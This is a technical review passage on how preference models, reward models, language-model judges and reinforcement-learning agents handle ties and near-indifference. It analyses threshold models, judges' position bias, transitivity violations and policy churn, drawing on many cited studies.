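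However, the size of a learned threshold is partly a matter of convention. If a model already places every score gap in the training data in the correct interval, doubling all the scores and boundaries lowers the loss without changing any verdict. Afsharrad and colleagues proved that the best fit in this case is infinitely large and found that the boundaries kept growing throughout training, so they added a penalty on large boundaries. The fitted threshold then depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the annotators, and its size is meaningful only relative to the scores.

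### The annotator's threshold and the learned reward

In all of these models, the threshold helps describe the annotator. It explains why an annotator reported a tie at a given score gap. The learned reward is still one number per response, so an agent that chooses the response with the highest reward follows a weak order unless its designers also apply the threshold to its choices.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method in which a language model writes several arguments on a moral question, which then compete in a tournament that allows ties. The method fits Rao–Kupper strengths to the results and rewards each argument with its strength minus a penalty for length. The tie parameter, which sets the threshold for indifference, affects the reward only through the fitted strengths. If two arguments of equal length differ by 0.1 in strength, training favours the stronger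 one, even if the fitted model predicts a tie.

A reward gap below the threshold can strongly affect even a policy that doesn't simply pick the highest reward. In DPO, a gap of d means that training has multiplied the reference model's odds of producing the higher-reward response over the other by exp(d/β). With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies those odds by about 148. With ν = 3, the Rao–Kupper classifier classifies any gap below 0.85 as a tie, so the same model can label two responses as tied even though training has greatly raised the odds of producing one over the other.

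When the gap between two responses is exactly zero, the trained model keeps the reference model's odds between them, which may not be even. If the reference model gave one response three times as often as the other, the trained model will too.

Ties in the training data bring rewards closer together, as Chen and colleagues' experiment shows, but do not make them equal. The remaining differences still determine which response ranks first.

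Designers may have good reason to leave the annotators' threshold out, because a difference that one person cannot see may still be real, and many people's votes can reveal it. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 and ν = 3. About 50 per cent of votes will be ties, 27 per cent will favour the better response and 23 per cent the worse one. Although each rater's most probable verdict is a tie, around 2,800 votes would give an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant lead for the better response.

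A reward model's own error may also require a threshold, but of a different size from the annotators' threshold. The size would depend on how much relevant data the model was trained on, whereas the annotators' threshold depends on their perception and their instructions. An α copied from a Rao–Kupper model is suited to predicting people's verdicts, and could be far too large or too small to allow for errors in the rewards.

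### Whether ties mean near-equality

The tie models assume that raters declare ties mainly when two options are close in value. Tang and colleagues questioned this for chatbot leaderboards, where a draw usually moves two models' ratings closer together. For each Chatbot Arena vote, in order, they predicted the result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They used four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of Bradley–Terry.

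Leaving out the updates for draws improved the predictions by about 1 to 3 per cent in relative terms on average, depending on the system, even though the results being predicted still included draws. For Elo on one dataset, accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0 per cent. Leaving out the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 user queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as common for queries with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 times as common for those with a subjectivity of 0. For example, two chatbots that both know the capital of France will probably tie on that question even if one is much better at writing code. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no relation to how often they drew, except among the most unequal pairs, where draws were 4 to 11 per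 cent less common.

This last result is weaker evidence against the tie models than it may seem. If equal chatbots tie 35 per cent of the time, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that ties will be only 7 per cent less common at a gap of 100 Elo points, and 24 per cent less common at 200 points. We should therefore expect a nearly flat relationship between rating gap and tie rate unless many of the pairs had larger gaps.

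The ratings are also assigned to chatbots, while users judge particular responses. Two responses to an easy question may well be almost equal in value even if one chatbot is more capable overall. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally capable. However, it doesn't show that users declare draws between responses of clearly different quality. A reward model scores each response separately, so it can give similar scores to two correct answers to an easy question.

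But the threshold could also vary. Users may care less about small differences on easy questions, and so declare more ties at the same gap. Similarly, Guo and colleagues mention research on Test cricket, where draws don't depend strongly on the strengths of the teams.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that a single tie parameter could not adequately model ties in Chatbot Arena. The standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10 per cent when fitted to the frequency of ties. Letting the parameter vary from pair to pair reduced these errors by a factor of about 100. Part of this improvement is expected because the larger model has at least one extra parameter per chatbot, but the improvement also suggests that some pairs tie much more readily than others with the same score gap.

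Suppose each chatbot x contributed a fixed amount g(x) to the threshold, so that x beat y when its score exceeded y's by more than g(x) + g(y). The noise-free verdicts would then form an interval order, with each chatbot's interval extending g(x) either side of its score. Ameli and colleagues instead multiply each chatbot's contribution by a number that depends on its opponent, which does not guarantee an interval order or even transitivity.

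Ties may also reflect what a judge pays attention to. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a language model compare documents such as cover letters and name the features on which they differ. Their statistical model first gives the probability that the judge mentions a feature, then the probability that each document comes out ahead on it. The chance of a mention rises with the size of the difference, but each feature also has its own baseline. A judge that rarely comments on prose style would therefore often give no verdict on it, even when two letters differ greatly in style.

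## Tie verdicts from language-model judges

Developers now collect many comparisons from language models rather than people, and these judges also produce ties. A tie may occur because two responses get the same grade, because the judge's answer changes when the responses swap places, because the prompt offers "tie" as an option, or because an engineer decided to ignore small differences in score. These procedures imply different kinds of order, so a high tie rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the ties were produced.

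### Coarse grades

A judge that grades each response separately in whole numbers sorts the responses into buckets. If each response keeps its grade, the verdicts form a weak order, as they would with any rounded scores.

A judge's grades can be coarse even on a fine scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different grades, and 67 per cent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16 per cent under the reference scores.

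Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs directly, with "tie" as a permitted answer. The separate grades tied on 59.8 per cent of these pairs, but the direct comparisons tied on only 3.9 per cent. For 3,662 of the pairs, the grades tied even though the reference scores favoured one response. When comparing these pairs directly, the judge named a winner in 97.9 per cent of them and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3 per cent when the reference scores were close and 94.1 per cent when they were far apart. The separate grades therefore failed to show some large differences that the judge could detect in direct comparisons.

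A judge usually prints its most probable grade. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, give an example of two stories that both have a most probable grade of 5 out of 5, but probability-weighted average grades of 3.84 and 3.31. They tested several ways of turning such probabilities into a grade, using pairs from RewardBench in which one response is known to be better. The table shows how often GPT-4o's grades tied, and how often the unrounded averages picked the better response in those tied pairs.

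| Grade used | Scale | Pairs tied | Accuracy of averages on tied pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable | 1 to 9 | 17% | 72% |
| Most probable | 1 to 99 | 20% | 73% |
| Average, rounded | 1 to 9 | 16% | 67% |
| Average, rounded | 1 to 99 | 3% | 53% |

A finer scale doesn't help if the judge keeps giving the same few numbers. Rounded averages on the 99-point scale leave few ties, and breaking those ties with the unrounded averages does little better than guessing. These ties are much better evidence of a real limit on what the judge can tell apart.

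### Disagreement between presentation orders

Judges often have a position bias, so evaluators commonly run each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders. If the judge picks a different winner each time, the evaluators record a tie.

Suppose the judge compares scores but adds a positive bonus b to whichever response comes first. It then picks x if s(x) − s(y) > −b when x comes first, but only if s(x) − s(y) > b when x comes second. So x wins in both orders exactly when its score exceeds y's by more than b. If the scores are closer than that, the judge picks whichever response comes first, and its two answers disagree. The recorded verdicts therefore form a semiorder with threshold b. The same holds for a judge that favours the second response, with the size of the bias as the threshold.

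For example, if three responses score 5, 5.7 and 6.4 and the bonus is 1, the third beats the first in both orders and the other two pairs tie. The three cups of tea follow the same pattern, but here the judge can always tell the responses apart, and the threshold comes from the bias and the rule for combining the two answers.

The threshold can disappear if one averages the judge's probabilities over the two orders before naming a winner, an option Wang, Zhang and Choi point out. Suppose the judge picks x with probability 0.9 when x comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The judge favors a different winner in each order, but the average is 0.6, so x wins. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a constant position bias, the average is above one half exactly when x has the higher score. The same probabilities then give a weak order when averaged and a semiorder when a winner is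 named separately for each order.

Random variation in the judge's answers also creates ties. If the noise is independent between the two orders and follows the Bradley–Terry model, the judge's two answers work like the pair of votes that gave the Davidson model earlier, with score gaps doubled and the factor 2ν in the tie term equal to exp(b) + exp(−b). Two equally good responses then tie half the time even without position bias. A tie is the most probable verdict whenever the gap is below ln(exp(b) + exp(−b)), which is 0.69 when b is 0 and close to b when b is large. The most probable verdicts form a semiorder, though those from a single round may not.

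#### When the bias varies

The semiorder is guaranteed only if the bias is the same size for every pair. Otherwise each pair has its own threshold, which rules out cycles but does not guarantee transitivity.

For example, a judge's position bias might be much larger when it compares a long response with a short one than when it compares responses of similar length. The judge could then rank a long response above a medium one and the medium one above a short one, but tie the long and short ones.

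A simple check is which position wins when the two orders disagree. If the judge always favours the same position, its bias at least has a constant direction. If each position sometimes wins, b is not constant, though the verdicts could still form a semiorder as long as only the direction of the bias varied.

#### Order-induced ties in practice

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured these ties in relevance judging, where a model decides which of two passages better answers a search query. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages that people had already graded for relevance. Each model had to pick a winner with the passages shown in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory answers as ties. The tie rate ranged from about 24 to 45 per cent, depending on the model and the set of passages. When a model picked the same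 passage in both orders, it was right 85 to 93 per cent of the time.

Ties became more common as the comparisons became harder, which fits a threshold. But the models also tied nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an irrelevant one. In about three quarters of all ties, the model gave its chosen passage a probability above 0.95 in both orders. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a position bias, the bias in these cases was larger than the score gap by at least 2.9. Random variation therefore poorly explains most of these ties. The ties could still form a semiorder, but its threshold would be wide enough to cover differences that are obvious to people.

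In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report order-sensitive pairs separately. Their benchmark, Lit2Test, asks four language models to propose a research idea for each of 200 groups of papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro compares every pair of proposals in both orders and may declare a tie. Of the 1,200 pairs, 250 were order-sensitive, meaning the winner changed or at least one answer was a tie. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the other 950. They argue that a reversal marks a comparison the judge cannot resolve, and that averaging the two answers would erase this information.

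| Models compared | Bradley–Terry gap | Order-sensitive pairs out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 72 |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.55 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 | 1.47 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 1.99 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.02 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.54 | 16 |

Order-sensitive pairs were most common between models of similar ability. Either a constant position bias or random variation would produce this pattern. The ranking of the four models was the same whether the researchers left these pairs out or counted all 250 as ties.

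### Tie options and tolerances

When a prompt offers "tie" as an answer, the judge applies its own standard of equality. If it declares a tie whenever the difference in quality is below a fixed amount, its verdicts form a semiorder. If it counts how many requirements each response meets and declares a tie when the counts are equal, its verdicts form a weak order. If it uses different criteria for different pairs, its verdicts may not form an order.

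The wording of the prompt can change this standard considerably. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether pairs of biological hypotheses described the same mechanism. In some pairs, the researchers had replaced the first step of the causal chain. The judge labelled 38 per cent of these pairs different without a rubric, 83 per cent with the study's standard rubric, and 96 per cent with a rubric that went through the chain step by step. Swapping the order of the hypotheses changed only 5.6 per cent of the verdicts in the study's controlled tests.

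The experiment suggests that a tie verdict may usually stay the same when the responses swap places, yet still depend heavily on the instructions. The task was to judge whether two hypotheses are the same, which differs slightly from judging which of two responses is better.

An engineer can also set a tolerance and treat smaller differences as ties. If each response has one stored score, this is the fixed-margin rule, and the verdicts always form a semiorder. If the tolerance applies to the output of a direct comparison, the verdicts may not form a semiorder, because the results for x against y and y against z do not determine the result for x against z.

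### TrustJudge's two kinds of inconsistency

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how often judges' verdicts conflict and proposed a way to reduce the conflicts. They used 80 questions from MT-Bench and 500 harder ones from ArenaHard, with responses from strong and weak language models. Human reviewers checked the reference scores and comparisons. One test used 10,800 pairs of responses. Another used 43,200 comparisons within sets of four responses and 50,400 within sets of five.

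The first kind of conflict, called score-comparison inconsistency, occurs when the judge's separate grades for two responses do not match its direct comparison of them. The lower-graded response may win, the grades may differ when the comparison is a tie, or the grades may be equal when the comparison has a winner. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 23.3 per cent of pairs had such a conflict. Replacing the grade from 1 to 5 with an average based on the probabilities of grades from 1 to 100 reduced this to 14.9 per cent.

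Many such conflicts may only show that one procedure is coarser than the other. In Landesberg's matched pairs, the grades tied on 59.8 per cent and the direct comparisons on 3.9 per cent, so at least 55.9 per cent would count as conflicts even if the direct comparisons never contradicted the grades on pairs where the grades differed.

The second kind is pairwise transitivity inconsistency, which can take two forms:

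- Circular inconsistency: x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Either z beats x, which makes a full cycle, or x and z tie.
- Inequality inconsistency: x ties with y and y ties with z, but x and z do not tie.

A semiorder allows inequality inconsistency, as in the tea drinker's preferences. It does not allow circular inconsistency, even when x and z only tie, because strict preference in a semiorder is transitive.

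The study counts a set of four or five responses as a violation if any three of them show either form. A set without a violation is a weak order, so the violation rate is the share of sets that are not weak orders. Five responses with scores of 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.8 and a threshold of 1 form a semiorder but would count as a violation, so a judge whose sets all looked like this would have a violation rate of 100 per cent.

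#### What reduced the violations

The baseline method compares each pair in both orders and records disagreement as a tie. If the position bias is constant, this method creates a semiorder, so it can produce inequality violations by itself. The main TrustJudge method instead adds each outcome's probability (win, tie or loss) across the two orders and picks the outcome with the highest total. The table shows the percentage of sets with a violation.

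| Judge | Four responses, baseline | Four responses, TrustJudge | Five responses, baseline | Five responses, TrustJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42 | 8.07 | 54.69 | 17.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26 | 3.79 | 37.03 | 8.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23 | 1.94 | 15.22 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 11.70 | 2.83 | 24.33 | 6.01 |

Larger sets have more violations partly because they contain more triples. A set of five responses contains ten triples, while a set of four contains only four, and a set counts as a violation if even one of its triples is bad.

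With TrustJudge, the violation rate for five responses fell from 15.22 to 4.40 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. TrustJudge may have corrected real contradictions, but it may also have just produced fewer ties. A judge that never declares a tie cannot have an inequality violation, and its only circular violations are full cycles. The share of comparisons that matched the reference rose from 80.4 to 81.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 72.1 to 78.9 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model. This measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, so breaking ties can raise it even if many of the new winners are wrong.

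Users can also set a tolerance, and the study recommends a small positive one. Applying the tolerance to the averaged grades gives a semiorder. Comparing those grades directly would then show inequality violations, which the study treats as errors.

#### The split between the two forms

Wang, Song and colleagues report that most of the transitivity violations were inequality violations, the form that a semiorder permits. But a judge that tossed a coin in each order would also produce mostly inequality violations. Half of its pairs would tie, 59 per cent of its triples would have a violation, and 63 per cent of those violations would be of this form.

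*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which 85 to 90 per cent of transitivity violations were "tie-driven". If "tie-driven" means that the violation included a tie, chance could also explain this figure. If verdicts were random, 86 per cent of violations would include a tie at a tie rate of one third, and 90 per cent at a tie rate of 40 per cent. The category also mixes inequality violations with cases in which x beats y and y beats z but x and z tie, so its size cannot show whether the verdicts are close to a semiorder.

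The judges in TrustJudge were not choosing at random. If they had tossed a coin in both presentation orders, 94 per cent of sets of four would have failed to be weak orders, compared with the 7 per cent that failed for Llama-3.1-70B and 32 per cent for the smallest model. It is unclear whether the sets that failed are semiorders or contain real contradictions.

### How allowing ties affects transitivity

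Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a different rule for ties. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare responses from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Each judge saw each pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged the probabilities and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. In Bradley–Terry terms, this is a score gap of at most about 0.1.

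Comparing three responses in pairs can produce 27 sets of verdicts. Of these, 13 are weak orders and six are inequality violations, which a semiorder permits. The other eight are circular violations, which consist of two full cycles and six cases with a tie. Xu and colleagues list 14 patterns as non-transitive, apparently the six and the eight together. (Two of the printed patterns are ordinary rankings, which look like misprints for two that are missing.) Their totals therefore have the same problem as TrustJudge's.

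The middle band greatly increased these totals. For three models of similar ability, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 8.5 per cent of instructions with the band and 2.9 per cent without it. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 20.9 and 2.0 per cent. Without the band, almost all the violations must be full cycles, because averages of exactly one half are rare. Choosing winners at random would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time.

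GPT-3.5-Turbo had few cycles even though position bias affected at least one comparison on more than 96 per cent of instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, decided the winner once the position bias had cancelled out, so a judge's consistency can itself result from bias.

Position bias was closely connected with non-transitivity. Of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 non-transitive cases with the band, 67 included at least one pair for which the preferred response changed with the order of presentation. But a constant position bias cannot explain all the violations. If the bias were constant, averaging over the two presentation orders would give a semiorder with the band and a weak order without it, yet GPT-4-Turbo still had 23 violations without the band. Xu and colleagues also attribute non-transitivity to the judge's criteria, which may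 shift when responses are similar in quality.

They then tried several prompts with GPT-4-Turbo. Some asked the judge to reason before answering, some gave it a checklist of criteria, and some allowed ties. The table shows the number of non-transitive cases for the prompts that asked for reasoning.

| Prompt | With the band | Without the band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 144 | 92 |
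| Reasoning and checklist | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing ties makes the judge less transitive. The counts without the band strongly support this, but with the band the count falls slightly for one prompt and rises only slightly for the other. A likely reason is that explicit ties produce averages of exactly one half, so patterns containing ties are counted even without a band. Much of the increase could then be inequality violations. The counts do not separate the patterns, so we cannot tell from them whether the tie option made the judge less coherent or only revealed a threshold.

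### Distance to the nearest weak order

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measure how many verdicts would have to change to produce a weak order. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, giving 15 pairs per question, and had 13 judges compare every pair with the answers shown in both orders. In the easy version, the answers to each question come from six models of varying ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

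The distance counts the two orders separately, so each question has 30 verdicts. Feng and colleagues also report the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order. Multiplying this share by 15 gives the average number of unstable pairs per question.

| Judge | Unstable pairs, easy | Distance, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Distance, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.08 | 1.09 | 3.75 | 4.08 |
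| GPT-5-Chat | 2.15 | 2.16 | 6.54 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.40 | 2.49 | 6.90 | 7.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 | 3.41 | 8.60 | 8.87 |
| People | 2.18 | 2.24 | 4.98 | 6.52 |

A weak order gives the same verdict whichever response is presented first, so making a judge's verdicts fit one requires changing at least one verdict in each unstable pair. The distance is therefore at least the number of unstable pairs, and for most judges it is only slightly larger.

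If a forced-choice judge had exact scores and a constant position bias, its distance would equal the number of unstable pairs, because changing one verdict in each unstable pair would restore the ranking by score. The results are close to this, but they are weak evidence for a constant bias. When many pairs are unstable, few stable verdicts are left to contradict each other, so a disordered judge might not do much worse.

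The human figures mean something different, because different people judged the two orders of each pair. The unstable pairs in them include disagreements between people as well as any inconsistency within one person.

If a judge declares ties itself, a perfect semiorder can have a large distance. Suppose six answers have scores spaced 0.7 apart and the threshold is 1. Each answer ties with its neighbours and beats every answer further down, which gives five ties. The nearest weak order keeps three of these ties and breaks two. Each broken tie changes the verdict in both orders, so the distance is 4, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the hard questions, even though no pair is unstable.

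A fixed threshold may not fully explain judges' verdicts. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, the share of unstable pairs fell by 16.1 per cent and the distance by 11.0 per cent. They conclude that judges without a fixed rubric change their criteria from pair to pair. If so, responses do not keep the same scores in every comparison, and the argument for a semiorder no longer holds.

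### Which patterns to count

We can first tell a semiorder from disorder by looking at triples in which x beats y and y beats z. In a semiorder, x always beats z too. If the judge tosses a coin in each presentation order, x beats z only a quarter of the time. We should count inequality violations separately, because they distinguish a semiorder from a weak order.

If strict preference is transitive, the next step is to check sets of four for the 2+2 and 3+1 patterns. Verdicts with neither pattern form a semiorder, and verdicts with only 3+1 patterns form an interval order.

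The counts should be compared with a chance baseline that has the same tie rate as the judge, because a judge that ties more often will produce more semiorders by chance. If a coin toss decides the verdict in each order, half the pairs tie and 34 per cent of sets of four are semiorders, compared with the earlier figure of a quarter for three equally likely verdicts. Another 9 per cent contain a 2+2 or 3+1 pattern, and in the remaining 56 per cent strict preference is not transitive.

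An old test of this kind applies to judges that cannot declare ties. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes how Kendall and Smith counted circular triads, which are cycles of three options, and turned the count into a coefficient of consistency. The test detects full cycles but does not show whether a set of ties is consistent with a threshold.

No published study appears to have made the full count for language-model judges. Wang, Song and colleagues separate circular from inequality violations, but do not count the four-response patterns or compare the results with chance. Existing data would probably be enough for the count, since the questions used by Feng and colleagues contain 9,750 sets of four answers, each with every comparison in both orders.

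### Defects or limits of discrimination

Wang, Song and colleagues regard ambiguous ties as a defect and try to break them. The best evidence for this is that the judge can often distinguish responses that it scored as tied. GPT-5 picked the better response in most of the pairs where its grades had tied, and GPT-4o's average grades also favored the better response in most of its tied pairs. In relevance judging, a tie between one of the best passages and an irrelevant one is also clearly a failure.

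*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues against treating inconsistency only as something to reduce. It finds that most inconsistency comes from close pairs, and that a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on these. Feng and colleagues also found that all 13 judges they tested were much less stable on the hard questions. People spent 10.4 minutes per comparison on these questions, instead of 7.3, and gave conflicting verdicts on a third of the pairs. The 2025 paper *Utility Engineering* also treats order effects as a possible expression of indifference.

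A tie is worth breaking if the extra information predicts which response is better. When GPT-4o's most probable grades on the nine-point scale tied, the averages correctly predicted the better response in 72 per cent of pairs, so many of those ties were avoidable. When the rounded averages on the 99-point scale tied, the unrounded averages were right in only 53 per cent of pairs. Breaking those ties would make the verdicts look more decisive but would barely improve their accuracy.

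Breaking ties by direct comparison can also be a poor use of computation. Landesberg compared methods for choosing the best of four responses, strictly accounting for the text processed. Comparing every pair did worse than grading each response separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and, in a smaller test, with GPT-5.

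## How agents act when value estimates are too close to separate

An agent has to act even when it cannot separate the values of two actions, whereas a judge comparing two responses can record a tie. A delivery robot at a junction must turn left or right even if its estimates for the two routes differ by less than their error. Its behaviour then depends on its rule for choosing, and under some rules many small mistakes add up to a large loss.

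### Four rules for choosing

Suppose an agent has stored scores of 5, 5.7 and 6.4 for options A, B and C, and has a margin of 1.

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest score. The agent then picks C over B as firmly as it picks C over A, so its choices follow a weak order and don't depend on how far apart the scores are.

Under softmax, another common rule, the agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the option's score and the temperature T sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, the agent picks A 14 per cent of the time, B 28 per cent and C 57 per cent. Its average score is about 0.4 lower than if it always picked C. For two options, softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap divided by T, so it has no threshold until someone sets a level q.

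Economists call softmax the Luce model, and Ok and Tserenjigmid class it as maximally rational. Their method, described earlier, keeps every option that is at least λ times as likely as the most likely one. Under softmax, these are exactly the options whose scores are within T × ln(1/λ) of the highest. With T = 1 and λ = 0.4, the margin is 0.92, so the method keeps B and C and drops A. The margin doesn't depend on menu size, so choices from pairs never conflict with choices from larger menus.

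A third rule is to keep the current option unless a new one is better by more than the margin. The result depends on the order in which the options arrive. If the order is A, B, C, the agent keeps A when it sees B, then switches to C, but if the order is B, A, C, it keeps B throughout. Whatever the order, the agent ends within the margin of the best option it has seen, because it only switches to a better option and, when the best one arrives, it either takes it or already holds something within the margin of it.

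The last rule is to choose at random among the options that no other option beats by more than the margin. The agent is indifferent between A and B, so it might pick either when they are the only options. When C is added, A drops out but B stays, because C beats only A by more than the margin. In a weak order, two equally ranked options would either both stay or both drop out.

| Rule | Choice from A, B and C | Order behind the choices | Does arrival order matter? |
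| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the highest score | C | Weak order | Only for exact ties |
| Softmax | Any, most often C | Semiorder at each level q | No |
| Keep the current option unless beaten by the margin | B or C | Semiorder | Yes |
| Choose among the unbeaten options | B or C | Semiorder | No |

### The action gap

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents estimate the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward they can expect if they take that action now and act as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best.

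Action gaps are often small because one poor action rarely ruins everything that follows. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent with an endless supply of cake. Each slice brings a reward of 1 and a 50 per cent chance of ending up permanently in a bad state. Abstaining is worth 0, and eating one slice and then abstaining is worth −ε for a small ε, so the gap is only ε. But an agent that mistakenly prefers cake will eat it every time, which is worth −ε/(1 − γ/2), or about −1.98ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

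One modified learning rule calculates an action's value as if the agent will repeat the action whenever it leads back to the same state. In the cake example, this nearly doubles the gap between the two actions' values without changing which action is best. The new rule helped an agent balance a simulated bicycle, a task in which each decision covers a hundredth of a second and has very little effect. Related rules improved scores on Atari video games. The choice of rule can also change whether an agent is indifferent. With an indifference margin of 1.5ε, an agent would be indifferent between eating the cake and abstaining under the standard values, but would abstain under the new ones.

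*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) proves, for environments that change over time, that if no value estimate is off by more than ε, the gap between the top two actions can shrink by at most 2ε. An estimated gap above 2ε therefore guarantees that the agent has found the best action. Treating smaller gaps as ties is the fixed-margin rule with a margin of 2ε.

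When estimation errors are unbounded, the agent picks the worse of two actions whenever the errors favour it by more than the true gap in value. If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, this happens 36 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.1, but only 4 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.5. Mistakes on small gaps lose little value, and the expected loss peaks at about 0.05, when the gap is about 0.21. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, point out that such mistakes also change which situations the agent learns from, so they can destabilise later training.

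*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) shows how the loss from estimation errors depends on the number of states with a small gap in value between the best two actions. If errors are at most ε, the agent can choose the wrong action only in states where the gap is at most 2ε, and each mistake loses at most 2ε. If the share of states with gaps below some size is proportional to that size, halving the errors halves both the share of states where mistakes are possible and the maximum loss from each mistake. The upper bound on the average loss therefore falls by three quarters.

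### Policy churn

An agent's highest-valued action can also change as it trains. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this in two Atari-playing agents that estimate action values with neural networks. After a single training update, the highest-valued action changed in about 9 per cent of states for one agent and 6 per cent for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the action to change in 10 per cent of states, the median guess was 1,000. A typical agent performs ten million updates, so its highest-valued action changes about a million times per state.

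Most of these flips were between actions with different effects. Giving the agents extra actions that did nothing new barely changed the rate. Small gaps between action values played a part, since a learning rule that widens those gaps reduced the flips substantially. Two actions can have almost the same value and still do different things, as when a character can go up and then left or left and then up.

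Small gaps between value estimates do not alone explain the rate of churn. Churn fell sharply when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear one, but persisted when they fixed the training data. They attribute churn to noisy updates in a network where each update can affect every state. In Pong, the agent's preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after its performance had stopped improving.

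Churn can even be useful. These agents normally take a random action now and then to discover new strategies, but in many games they learned well without doing so, because churn already varied their behaviour. When the researchers removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games.

Later work has treated churn more as a problem. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found that changes in values cause changes in behaviour, which then bias the next round of values. At each update, their method penalises changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch of data, which reduced churn and improved learning in a range of tasks. The two results are compatible, because an agent can lose useful variety when it acts on an old copy of its network, yet benefit when its updates stop disturbing unrelated states.

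Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead looked at differences between separate training runs. They proved that two softmax agents will behave similarly if their temperature is proportional to the largest disagreement between their values. For example, if the agents' values differ by at most 0.5 and the temperature is 2, an agent choosing between two actions whose values are 0.5 apart picks the higher-valued one only 56 per cent of the time. Gaps between actions that are no larger than the disagreement between agents then have little effect on behaviour.

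A single run has no access to the other runs' values, so the method estimates the disagreement from two value networks trained side by side. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variance in reward, though learning was somewhat slower. The agent's near-indifference therefore shrinks gradually as its estimates converge, with no fixed cut-off.

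#### A flip is not indifference

Suppose an agent values left at 1.00 and right at 1.01 before an update, then left at 1.02 and right at 1.00 after it. If it always picks the option with the higher value, it strictly prefers right before the update and left after it. Its preferences form a weak order at each moment. An agent with an indifference margin of 0.05 would be indifferent both times.

A log that mixes the two moments shows each action chosen half the time, which could easily be mistaken for indifference. Freezing the network reveals the difference, because the first agent then repeats the same choice, while an agent that breaks ties at random keeps varying its choice.

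We can still combine many snapshots of a network into one set of preferences, for example with the unanimity rule for ensembles. But these preferences describe the training run as a whole, and there may be no single snapshot that has them.

### Margins in bandit algorithms

In a bandit problem, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. One family of algorithms tries every remaining arm equally often and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's.

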